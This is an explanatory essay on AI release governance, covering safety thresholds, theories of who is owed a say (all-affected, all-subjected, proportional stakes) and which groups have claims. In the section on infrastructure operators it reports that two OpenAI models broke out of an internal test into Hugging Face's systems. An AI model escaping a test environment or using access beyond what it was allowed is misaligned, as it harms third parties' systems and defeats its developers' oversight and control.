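# Who should be consulted in setting AI safety thresholds and release decisions

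## What is decided when a threshold is set or a model is released?

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions or producing images. The companies that train these models, known as developers, sell access to them and let other firms build them into products. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models. A developer decides how much risk from its model is too much, when and to whom it will offer the model, and what to do if the model causes harm. Governments have begun to take part in these decisions, but most of the people affected have no vote or contract that gives them influence over the people deciding. AI governance draws on democratic theory and the practice of older hazardous industries to consider which of them should be consulted, and about what.

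The benefits and dangers of AI are both large, and both are unevenly distributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, and also reports useful work in healthcare, research and education. At least 700 million people use the leading systems each week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably under a tenth. The report also says that several developers released models in 2025 without knowing whether they would help novices make biological weapons. Tests could not rule this out, so the developers added extra safeguards.

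### Thresholds, releases and incidents

A threshold is a level that someone sets in advance, and crossing it triggers closer scrutiny, added safeguards or a halt. Thresholds differ in the quantity they apply to.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The law presumes that models above it pose a systemic risk and puts heavier duties on their developers. Operations are easy to count, even early in development, but they are a poor measure of danger because a small model may have a harmful skill that a larger one lacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look.

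A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, beyond which the developer must add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers' published safety policies mostly rely on capability thresholds because testing a model's skill is easier than estimating the chance that somebody will use it to kill people.

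A risk threshold is a limit on that chance itself, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Aviation has used such thresholds for decades. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

The release decision covers whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. It is rarely a simple yes or no. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists gradual release, access restricted to certain users and hosted access among the options. It adds that developers often use their newest models internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they decide to do this than about how they decide on external release.

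Incident response begins after a model has caused harm or nearly caused it. The developer has to contain the problem, notify people, find out what happened and repair what it can. It may suspend or recall the model, and someone must then decide whether to make it available again. This is another release decision, made with new evidence about what can go wrong.

### How a limit on risk becomes a test of a model

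Suppose releasing a model would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 1,000 people. That works out to 0.1 expected deaths a year, or one per decade on average. The average is a little misleading, because in almost all decades nobody would die from such an event, and in a rare one 1,000 people would die at once.

In the process Koessler et al. describe, the decision-maker first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the pathways from an AI model's abilities to the harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the analysts pair it with safeguards that should bring the risk back down.

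Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one group every ten years, on average, makes a serious attempt at a biological weapon that would kill 1,000 people, and that the model's help would add 1 in 1,000 to the group's chance of success. The added risk per year is then 0.1 × 0.001, which is the 1 in 10,000 above. If the risk threshold for an event of this size is 1 in 100,000 a year, the model's help may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the chance of success. Biologists would have to judge what test result corresponds to that much help, and the developer would write that result into its policy as the capability threshold. The model in this example gives ten times too much help, so the developer may release it only with safeguards that cut the help tenfold, for instance by blocking nine out of ten such groups from getting any. If no safeguard can do that, the developer may not release the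 model.

In practice, the risks are hard to estimate. There is little data from past incidents, and the existing knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A developer that knows the threshold also has a motive to produce a low estimate. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions about frontier models but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

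A developer that sets a capability threshold without a risk threshold still decides to accept some risk, but doesn't say how much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these policies, interprets one developer's capability thresholds as implicit risk tolerances. Developers can't look up the right amount of risk to accept because, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), there are no widely agreed criteria for when an AI risk passes from acceptable to intolerable.

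### What measurement cannot settle

Each of these decisions has a factual part and a value part. How likely the harm is and how many people it would kill are factual questions, however hard they are to answer. Whether that risk is too much, for whom, and in return for what are questions of value. The questions of value would remain open even if the estimate in the example were perfect and every expert agreed on a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths.

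One thing left to decide is the limit itself. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that regulators apply to accidents with 1,000 deaths. British limits for transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. The hypothetical release, at 1 in 10,000, is exactly at the unacceptable level. Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels treat 1 in a billion as unacceptable, and the release's risk is 100,000 times higher than that. Some of the gap may reflect differences in what the rules cover, but measuring the model further would not settle which limit to use.

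Setting a threshold also means deciding whether a thousand deaths at once are worse than a thousand deaths one at a time. Someone who cares only about expected deaths will say they are not. The Dutch nuclear limit gives extra weight to deaths that happen together. It permits a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people but only 1 in a billion for one that kills a thousand, so an accident a hundred times as deadly has to be ten thousand times as unlikely.

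The expected number of deaths also leaves out who would die. If the 1,000 victims could be anyone on Earth, the release adds about 1 in 80 billion to each person's yearly risk of death, too little for anyone to notice. If they would all come from one town of 100,000 people, it adds 1 in a million to each resident's yearly risk, which is the limit many regulators set for individual risk. The total is 0.1 expected deaths a year in both cases. The town may also be in a country where hardly anyone uses the model, while the customers who benefit live elsewhere. Some regulators do consider who is exposed. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

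Shipping regulators have tried to calculate how much benefit justifies one expected death, using aviation companies' revenues to measure benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because much of the good it might do, such as a basic scientific discovery, may never appear in a developer's revenue. The decision also involves how much effort a developer should put into safety, such as whether it owes the people at risk another year of work if that would halve the risk.

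Values also enter into the risk estimate, so fact and value are not perfectly separate. Somebody has to choose which harms to count. A rule limited to direct effects would include the victims of an attack and exclude workers who lose their jobs to AI. Somebody also has to choose the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues describe developers who measure only the risk a new model adds to a baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's, and warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. In the example, ten developers who each add a separate 1 in 10,000 chance together produce a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000, though each may have stayed within its own limit. Finally, real estimates come as ranges. If experts can say only that the chance lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, someone must decide whether it would be worse to hold back a safe model or to release a dangerous one.

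The distinction is still worth keeping because it shows what kind of help each question needs. A virologist can say how much harder it is to grow a pathogen than to read about growing it, but she has no special standing on whether the town should bear the risk. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limit. The Frontier Model Forum, speaking for developers, accepts that setting one requires "normative tradeoffs" and should involve stakeholders, but "involve" can mean very different things.

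### What being consulted can mean

The standard vocabulary comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) looked at federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods and ranked forms of participation by how much power they gave residents over the result. The ranking has eight rungs in three groups. The right-hand column applies them to the invented release.

| Group | Rung | What it would mean for the release |
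|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation | The developer puts people on a board to win their support |
| | Therapy | The developer treats public worry as the problem and tries to cure it |
| Tokenism | Informing | The developer publishes its estimate and its limit, and takes no replies |
| | Consultation | It runs a survey or a hearing, then decides |
| | Placation | It gives some people seats on a panel, and judges their advice itself |
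| Citizen power | Partnership | It negotiates the limit with representatives, under rules that neither side can change alone |
| | Delegated power | Representatives hold most of the seats on the deciding body, or a veto if talks fail |
| | Citizen control | Representatives run the whole process |

Consultation here means asking for people's views before someone else makes a decision. It gives them no vote or veto. Arnstein criticized consultation when officials offered nothing more, because residents had no assurance that anyone would heed them. She also observed that the answers depend heavily on the questions. In survey after survey, poor mothers asked for small playgrounds, but most did not know what else they could have asked for, and Arnstein suspected that they might have ranked free health insurance higher. A developer would repeat this mistake if it asked the public to choose between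 two sets of safeguards without mentioning the option of delay.

Consultation can still change a decision. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed lessons in shopping because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Residents in Philadelphia won more power, including five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. The city's planners also had to settle any differences with the residents' organisation before sending a plan to the council, which kept the final veto.

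Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) apply the ladder to AI in *Position: The Right to AI* and place users at informing or consultation "at best". They argue that individuals and communities have a right to much more, including a role in shaping risk thresholds.

Whether or not that claim succeeds, it needs its own argument, because the reasons that support one rung do not automatically support the next. People in the town have a good claim to be told about the risk, since they cannot prepare for a danger they have never heard of. Their claim to be asked is stronger if they know something that the developer does not, as the Denver residents did. Such knowledge is a reason to listen to them, but not enough reason to give them part of the decision. A veto needs still more justification, because it is a power over other people. If the town blocks the release, those who would have gained from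 the model are also owed a justification, perhaps including patients whom a new drug would have saved. And because a veto holder can stop a release but cannot bring one about, the more people hold vetoes, the fewer models anyone will release, whether or not the models are dangerous.

Arnstein's complaint about empty consultation is a good reason to distrust a developer that holds a hearing and then announces that it has involved the public, but it does not show that everyone with a claim to be heard also has a claim to decide. There are arrangements between being heard and deciding, as she acknowledged when she wrote that the real world might have 150 rungs with less sharp distinctions among them. For example, a developer that had to publish the advice it received, and answer it in writing before the release, would still decide alone but would find the advice much harder to ignore.

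## Must everyone affected by a decision have a say in it?

The case for consulting outsiders usually starts from the all-affected principle, the idea that people should be able to influence the decisions that affect them. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates it with the plot of a novel. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The climate improves in some places, but others get worse storms, and the countries harmed have no democratic means of influencing him. Under the principle, they should have one, even if every American supports the project.

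Defenders of the principle disagree about who counts as affected and what counts as having a say. Its opponents think the right to take part comes from something else, such as having to obey the decision or belonging to the community that makes it.

### From a rule for guardians to a theory of democracy

The principle goes back to a maxim in Emperor Justinian's sixth-century law code: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) points out that the maxim began as a rule of Roman private law. It applied to guardians who shared responsibility for one ward. Requiring everyone's approval is a stronger demand than giving everyone a say, because any one guardian could block the others. But a ward had only a few guardians, and everybody knew who they were.

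The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he almost immediately began listing its problems. He asked whether a person should vote on schooling but not zoning, since the two affect a city's residents differently, and whether people who pay more tax should have more votes. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people ought to vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them. Dahl took the suggestion seriously. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, quotes his later remark that the "real absurdity" was the lack of any system of government that effectively represented this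 joint interest.

Theorists now call the question of who belongs to the deciding group the "boundary problem", the name Frederick Whelan used in a pioneering 1983 paper. A vote cannot settle it, because before a country can hold a referendum on who may vote, somebody must decide who may vote in that referendum, and so on without end.

Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, uses Northern Ireland to illustrate the problem of deciding who should have a vote. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the British government represented the people of Great Britain. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have regarded those borders as arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats, and a correct count of the votes would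 not settle who should have been allowed to vote. Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot solve the problem, since democracy is a method for a group that already exists. Arrhenius disagrees. The all-affected principle is the obvious candidate for a solution because it defines the group by whose interests are affected, which doesn't require another vote.

### What counts as being affected, and as having a say

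Suppose a country is deciding whether to build a dam that would take water from farmers downstream in another country. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) distinguishes three standards for deciding whose interests count.

| Version | Who has a claim | The farmers' position |
|---|---|---|
| Actually affected | Everyone whose interests the decision does change | They have a claim if the country builds the dam |
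| Probably affected | Everyone whose interests it is likely to change | They have a claim if the country is likely to build it |
| Possibly affected | Everyone whose interests it could change | They have a claim either way |

Theorists also disagree about what people with a claim should get. Some would give an equal vote to everyone whose interests the decision affects beyond some minimum. Others would give more votes to people with more at stake. The least demanding view is that everyone should have some influence, which may be much less than a vote. Fung and Gray count speaking at a council meeting, joining a protest and belonging to a trade union as influence. They also count a legal duty on the decision-maker to review how its decisions affect people, though they admit this is weaker than voting.

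Dahl and Goodin apply the principle to governments. Most contributors to the 2024 volume extend it to companies, charities and other private bodies, so they would have reason to extend it to AI developers too. Under Fung's version, which covers all these kinds of organisation, a person should have influence over an organisation if, and only if, its decisions regularly or deeply affect that person's important interests.

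Fung thinks people can have this influence without doing anything. Workers can influence their wages by bargaining with their employer or voting for a politician who will raise the minimum wage. But on his account, they also have influence if generous welfare payments make it easier to refuse a bad job, or if local custom shames employers who pay badly. This makes the principle much easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. Fung concedes that even a dictator's subjects have weak influence, because the dictator avoids provoking them to overthrow him. He answers that influence must pass some threshold and be fairly distributed before it counts as democratic, but he doesn't say where the threshold is.

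### Why the group tends towards everyone

Robert Goodin, a political theorist, argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that giving a say only to the people a decision actually affects is incoherent. Who is affected depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who votes, so nobody can say who was entitled to vote until the vote is over.

The dam shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the upstream country votes alone and approves the dam. The farmers lose their water, so they were entitled to vote and the result is improper. The country votes again with the farmers included, and their votes defeat the dam. Because the farmers now keep their water, the decision has changed nothing for them, so they had no right to vote.

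Giving a vote to everyone whom either result would affect includes the farmers whatever happens, but it could leave out people with an interest in which options are on the ballot. Somebody chose to put "dam or no dam" on the ballot and to leave off a canal, or a dam with payments to the farmers. Including everyone with an interest in that choice means including everyone whom any possible proposal could affect. Limiting the vote to people whom the decision will probably affect is still circular, because the probability of a dam depends partly on who votes. And since almost any government could adopt a policy that affects almost anyone, Goodin ends up "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere."

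Fung accepts that who is affected depends on what is decided, but denies that this makes the principle incoherent. He imagines two neighbouring towns that each make their own decisions. As long as neither town's decisions harm the other, both satisfy the principle. If one starts building power plants that send toxins over the border, the other town's residents gain a claim to influence its decisions. Moving the border a few blocks might produce different decisions, but that is no reason to reject the old border. Goodin needs to include everyone only because he wants a single electorate that never has to change, whereas Fung would revise who is included whenever an organisation's effects change.

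This is a good reply when an organisation makes many similar decisions and can correct its mistakes, but it is weaker for a single irreversible decision. If the first power plant poisons the neighbouring town's only well for a century, the residents gain influence too late to prevent the harm. Someone has to estimate in advance whom the plant might harm, so Goodin's worry about possible effects applies again.

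Fung has a better argument against a worldwide electorate, which he takes from Dahl. A larger electorate can deal with more of the problems that matter to its members, but each member has less influence over what it does. In a worldwide electorate, everyone could vote on every local matter, but each vote would be one among billions and worth almost nothing.

Whelan objected that without a worldwide electorate, the all-affected principle would require a different set of voters for every decision. Fung accepts this. People already belong to several overlapping groups, such as a school council, a union and a city, and Dahl counted 1,467 distinct political entities in the New York metropolitan region alone. Arrhenius distinguishes an ideal from a method for making decisions. Utilitarians think we should maximise well-being, but they can still tell people to keep promises and obey the law, because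 people who tried to calculate the consequences of every action would often get them wrong. In the same way, the all-affected principle can be the right ideal even if no country could run its elections by it. This defence is sound, but people who share the ideal may still disagree about which workable arrangement comes closest to it.

### A say in proportion to stake

Dahl worried that the principle would give some people more votes than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) accept this in *Democracy and Proportionality*, proposing that power in any decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it, meaning how much the choice between the options matters to that person's interests. Strong feelings alone don't create a stake. National elections can give everyone one vote because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that when stakes are very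 unequal, equal votes disrespect the people with the most to lose, because others with little at stake can overrule them. People also control more of their own lives if they have more power over the decisions that matter most to them.

They also have a mathematical argument. Imagine three villages choosing a site for a shared clinic, with these benefits to each village (the numbers are invented):

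| Village | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| East | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| South | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 7 |

With one vote per village, North and South prefer A to B, and North and East prefer B to C, but East and South prefer C to A. Each site loses to another by two votes to one, so the villages could keep voting forever without settling on a site. If each village's vote is instead weighted by how much difference the choice makes to it, the cycle disappears. Between A and C, North votes for A with a weight of 10, while East and South vote for C with a weight of 1 each, so A wins by 10 to 2. A also beats B by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 9 to 2.

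This is because the winning margin in each vote equals the difference between the two sites' total benefits, and totals can always be ranked from highest to lowest. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general result that also allows extra concern for the badly off. *I*(*x*) is how well a person's interests fare under option *x*. A function *f* converts *I* into a score that rises more slowly as *I* gets higher, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. A person's weight in a choice between *x* and *y* is then |*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|. If everyone votes according to their interests, the option with the highest total score always wins.

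Giving people influence in proportion to their stake in a decision fixes several defects of majority rule. A majority with little at stake could no longer impose a great loss on a minority. Individual rights follow from the same idea, since nobody else has a comparable stake in what a person believes or where she lives. Dahl's Latin American friend would get some influence over American elections, though less than an American. The interests of children and future generations would still count in full. Trustees would represent people who cannot represent themselves, although Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not think parents should automatically get extra votes for their children.

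Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even if somebody could measure all the stakes, people would still need to vote, because a stake measures how much a decision matters to a person but not which option they want. We can know that a new airport matters a great deal to the people next to it without knowing whether they would rather have the jobs or the quiet.

Measurement is still the weakest part of the proposal. Stakes differ for every pair of options, so someone would have to measure them again whenever a new site was proposed. North would also have a good reason to exaggerate its 10. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that voters gain nothing by voting insincerely once the weights are set, but this only moves the incentive to cheat to when officials set the weights, and those officials have much of the power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer proportionality as a rough guide and admit that it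 would often be hard to apply in full.

Other philosophers object to unequal votes on principle. Niko Kolodny holds that if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say, because otherwise some people stand above others. The article *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* defends unequal weights against this objection when they reflect unequal stakes. I find the defence most plausible when people's stakes change from one decision to the next. A parent may have extra weight in decisions about schools and very little in decisions about harbour fees, without being ranked above or below anyone else.

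### The rejected suitors

In its simplest form, the all-affected principle holds that people should be able to influence any decision that affects them. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, imagined four men proposing to the same woman and asked whether all five should vote on whom she marries. The principle seems to imply that they should, since her answer may affect all the men deeply, but obviously they should not. Hayward (2024), in *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle*, describes how critics extend the point to groups. If a woman may choose her husband without consulting the men she rejects, perhaps a club or a country may choose its members, and run its own affairs, without consulting the people it leaves out.

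Fung avoids the marriage example by applying the principle only to organisations. This is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the case of a church that refuses to ordain a candidate. Anna Stilz, another contributor to the 2024 volume, argues that churches and universities can legitimately govern themselves without being democratic. Brighouse and Fleurbaey are less willing to make exceptions, and say that current laws on freedom of association give too little protection to democracy inside companies, patriarchal families and religious groups.

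Brighouse and Fleurbaey also argue that proportionality protects personal freedom, because other people have no stake in a purely personal matter. But a bride's choice of husband does affect the suitors she rejects, and if heartbreak counted as a stake, three rejected suitors might together outweigh her. The better reply is that heartbreak is the wrong kind of interest. No suitor had any claim to marry her, so she takes nothing from him by refusing. Brighouse and Fleurbaey can give this reply because they want a theory of justice to determine what counts as a stake.

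But this reply weakens the principle, because the theory of justice, rather than the fact of being affected, then largely determines who should have a say. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes a related complaint, that arguments for global democracy do not properly specify what is wrong with being affected. A new bakery may ruin the old one across the street without wronging its owner, whereas a factory that poisons his flour does wrong him. Both affect his livelihood, so we need a further argument about what people owe each other to explain why he should have influence over the factory but not over his competitor.

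### Consideration or compensation instead of a say

Some critics agree that decision-makers owe something to the people they affect but deny that they owe them a say. Christopher Heath Wellman, whom Hayward quotes, thinks that citizens have duties to people abroad and can carry them out without giving those people a political voice. *Defining the demos* (2012) proposes that democrats look at the limits of permissible action instead of who makes the decision. If the upstream country may not take the farmers' water, the farmers hardly need a vote on whether it should. If it may take the water as long as it pays, they need a fair price. Goodin also discusses remedies from international law and public economics that fall short of decision-making power.

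This objection is strong when the harm is a violation of rights. Joseph Carens, who writes about immigration, thinks that what a government decides about migrants matters more than who takes part in deciding. Stilz points out that a say may be of little use to a minority such as the Navajo, who can vote in American elections but are too few to protect their interests. A right that no majority may override would protect them better.

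This argument is less convincing when decision-makers don't know how their decisions affect people. Fung and Gray report an example that Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich use in the same volume. The Gates Foundation supported AIDS treatment in Botswana with about $100 million, and deaths from AIDS fell significantly. Meanwhile, infant mortality rose, and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics blame the foundation, because the AIDS work it funded paid far more than the usual rates and may have drawn doctors and other staff away from primary care. The foundation was certainly trying to consider the interests of people in Botswana, but they had little opportunity to influence its decisions, and a funder can mean well without knowing local conditions. Saunders-Hastings and Reich also argue that deciding for people what is good for them is disrespectful, even when it does them no harm.

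Compensation has a similar limit. Money can replace a lost harvest if someone finds out what it was worth, but it cannot do much for a person the decision has killed.

### People who must obey the decision

The rival all-subjected principle holds that people are owed a say in decisions that bind or coerce them. Someone who opens a bakery changes the options of the baker across the street but doesn't give him orders, whereas a legislature gives orders and enforces them with police and prisons. Because it substitutes its own judgement for that of the people who must obey, it owes them a justification that it doesn't owe to everyone it affects. If they help to make the law, they are to some extent governing themselves.

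This explains well why citizens have equal votes, since the law binds them all equally, however much they have at stake. It also avoids most of Goodin's circle, because a legislature usually knows whose conduct a law will govern before it votes, even when it can't predict the law's wider effects. The rejected suitors are no longer a problem either, because the woman's refusal does not coerce them.

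The principle does not always favour citizens over foreigners. Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist, has argued that a state's border laws coerce the outsiders they keep out, and that the state therefore owes those outsiders a democratic justification too. David Miller has replied that stopping people from entering one country isn't coercion, since they remain free to do many other things. Much of the dispute depends on whether blocking one option is enough to coerce somebody. States also make some laws that bind foreigners abroad, so even under an uncontroversial definition of subjection, the people subject to a state's laws would not be exactly the same people as its citizens.

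The all-subjected principle has more trouble with people whom a decision harms but does not bind. Nobody orders the downstream farmers to do anything, so under this principle a country could take all their water without owing them a say. A principle that gives a tourist a stronger claim over local parking rules than these farmers have over the dam leaves out something important. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct the principle sympathetically but conclude that it has serious difficulties. They suggest treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle, since being subject to a law is one way of being affected by it.

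A defender could answer that the farmers should ask their own government to protect them by treaty. Citizens of a well-run state can often rely on such protection, and can also ask the state to regulate private companies. Fung thinks that globalisation, privatisation and the growing power of other organisations have made this protection unreliable, and he admits that his argument depends on this empirical claim. The case for giving people a separate say over each company is weaker where governments can still protect their important interests by binding law.

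### A people with a shared life

Miller and Sarah Song defend another alternative, that the right group is a lasting political community. According to Hayward, Miller's reason is that people who identify with one another are more willing to make sacrifices for a common scheme. Democracy constantly requires such sacrifices. For example, a minority has to accept defeat without taking up arms, and it does so more readily if it trusts the majority and expects to win on another occasion. A minority can't expect to win later if the group is assembled for one decision and then dissolved.

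Song adds that political equality requires not only a vote but also schooling, free speech, protection from intimidation and representatives whom citizens can remove, and that it is mainly states that secure these. A worldwide electorate might give everyone a vote while leaving most people unable to learn what they were voting on. On this view, solidarity and the state make the vote worth having. The American political theorist Michael Walzer also values shared identity for its own sake, and critics who follow him fear that outsiders with votes could change the practices that define a community.

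I think this is the strongest argument against giving outsiders equal votes, but it is less useful for deciding where the boundary should be. The unionist and the nationalist both appealed to a people with a shared life, but they meant different peoples. States have often created the solidarity that they now cite to justify their borders.

Even borders drawn for administration can acquire this kind of importance over time. Hayward describes a 1970s plan to desegregate Detroit's schools by including the surrounding suburbs. Lower courts allowed it to cross district borders, which they said existed for administrative convenience. The Supreme Court reversed them in 1974, and Chief Justice Warren Burger stressed the value of local control. But hardly anyone thinks of a school district as a people. Americans could govern their schools together over a wider area, as they govern many other things,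 and the border kept black children in Detroit out of better-funded suburban schools.

Laura Valentini, also writing in the 2024 volume, offers a compromise between affectedness and membership. She lived in Britain during the referendum on leaving the European Union, which affected her greatly, but could not vote because she was not a citizen. She thinks she was entitled to some influence because she and others like her helped to sustain the country's cooperative arrangements. This would give a say to many residents without citizenship, but not to the farmers, who would still lose their water but contribute nothing to the country upstream.

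### Votes and hearings

Many of these disputes are about who may vote, and they matter much less when people are only being consulted. Officials can add people to a consultation after it has begun, whereas a list of voters has to be complete before the vote. If more farmers turn out to depend on the river, officials can hear them next month without discarding what the others said. Goodin's circle is therefore no reason to delay consulting the people officials already know about.

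Outsiders who testify at a hearing cannot outvote a nation or rewrite its customs, so Miller and Song can defend a bounded electorate and still support hearing foreigners. So can someone who would reserve votes for those whom the law binds. Wellman's position may even require consultation, since it is hard to give proper consideration to people's interests without finding out what those interests are. An official who could learn this from a reliable study would have less need to ask them.

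Other objections apply to hearings as well as votes. The woman with four suitors doesn't have to hold a hearing for them, and freedom of association protects some groups' right to decide without explaining themselves. Anyone who wants an organisation to consult outsiders must show how its decision differs from hers, for example because it endangers the outsiders' health. Officials also cannot listen carefully to a billion people, and most people do not have time to answer every organisation that affects them. Unequal stakes are a reason to try harder to reach those with the most to lose, who may be the least able to travel to a hearing or hire someone to speak for them.

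Wellman and Fung also disagree about what officials owe people after hearing them. Suppose the farmers testify and the country builds the dam anyway. Wellman could accept this if the officials had taken the farmers' interests seriously and met their other duties to them. Fung requires influence, which he defines as people's interests or preferences having some causal effect on the decision. The farmers need not get their way, but their testimony must have been able to affect the decision. Officials who had signed the construction contract before the hearing would fail that test, however long they listened.

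## When nearly everyone is affected, whose claims come first?

A developer that releases a general-purpose model has no list of the people it may affect, whereas officials planning a dam can find the farmers downstream. The developer's customers may live anywhere, and so may the people those customers harm. Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, researchers at Google DeepMind, said in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023) that everyone whom these technologies will affect should have a say in the principles that govern them. They added that this would be difficult, because someone would have to gather views from across the globe and gather them again whenever people changed their minds.

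In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) treats AI's reach as a reason to doubt calls to democratize it. Software crosses borders easily, so "the society that lives under AI is the global society", and anyone who wants to include more people in decisions about AI has no obvious place to stop. If almost everyone has some claim, a developer cannot choose whom to consult just by asking who is affected. It may still be able to decide whom to consult first by considering the reasons behind people's claims and how much they have at stake.

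### Seven groups with a claim

| Group | Main ground of the claim |
|---|---|
| Users | They rely on the model, and some of them cannot choose another |
| People harmed by others' use | They bear a risk that they never agreed to and may get nothing in return |
| Operators of exposed infrastructure | Attackers may turn the model on their systems, and they know how long repairs take |
| Workers whose jobs change | They may lose income or have to retrain |
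| Developers' employees | They must follow the company's orders, and they know things that outsiders don't |
| People abroad | They have no vote in the country that regulates the developer |
| Future people | They will inherit any effects that nobody can reverse |

Users are easy to reach, but most need less help to be heard. Someone who dislikes a new model can usually cancel her subscription, and the developer already has a commercial reason to find out what she wants. A user who can't leave is worse off. If a benefits office accepts applications only through a chatbot, an applicant must follow the office's rules as well as live with the model's mistakes, so even a supporter of the all-subjected principle would give her a say. But much of her claim is against the office, because it chose the chatbot and could have kept a telephone line open.

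People harmed by fraud or a biological attack carried out with AI cannot protect themselves by cancelling a subscription. Their claim is like a baker's claim against a factory that poisons his flour, and it is hard to think of a theory of justice that would dismiss it.

Workers are a harder case. A translator whose clients switch to a model may have no more right to block its release than a bakery has to block a new competitor. But she may have a claim to be heard about how fast the change comes and what help she gets. A government could meet a large part of that claim with income support and training, and it would need to consult her about those more than about the capability threshold for pathogens.

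Infrastructure operators have a large stake in these decisions and useful knowledge to contribute. In September 2026, state legislators warned in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that if researchers cannot reliably keep models from going rogue, much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk. Two OpenAI models had recently broken out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. During those days, the operator knew more about what the models had done than their developer did. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant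 to release, so consulting operators only before a public release would have been too late.

People abroad also belong to the other groups. A hospital administrator in Nairobi may use the model and also have to defend her network against it. But her government may have little power over the developer, which sets her apart. Christian Ryan, an Anthropic employee who signed the staff statement on the pace of AI discussed below, described himself as a foreign national and called American support for the effort "existential".

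### One thousand maintainers and eight billion others

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding security flaws in a widely used piece of software. The developer can release the model now, or wait three months so that the software's maintainers can fix the flaws first. The stakes below are invented. They measure how much the choice of date matters to each person, whichever date that person prefers.

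| Group | People | Stake each | Total stake | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintainers | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Users of the model | 1 million | 1 | 1 million | 11% |
| Everyone else | 8 billion | 0.001 | 8 million | 88% |

Although each maintainer has 100,000 times as much at stake as a distant person, the distant people together have 80 times as much at stake as the maintainers. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule that power should be proportional to stake would therefore give the maintainers, as a group, only about 1% of the votes. Even if every maintainer and user wanted to wait, 57% of everyone else would be enough to outvote them.

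In a consultation, unlike a vote, one person with the right information can change the decision. Consulting each of the 1,000 maintainers for half an hour would take 500 hours, or about six weeks' work for two people. Doing the same for the other 8 billion people would take 4 billion hours, or a year's work for 2 million people.

Most of those 8 billion conversations would also waste the time of the person answering. If one unit of stake is worth $100, a maintainer has $10,000 at stake and would gladly give up half an hour to protect it. A distant person has 10 cents at stake, so the time she would need to study the developer's test results is worth more than she could gain from even a perfect decision. But 8 billion people with 10 cents each at stake have $800 million at stake together, and nobody will protect that sum if they all sensibly ignore the question.

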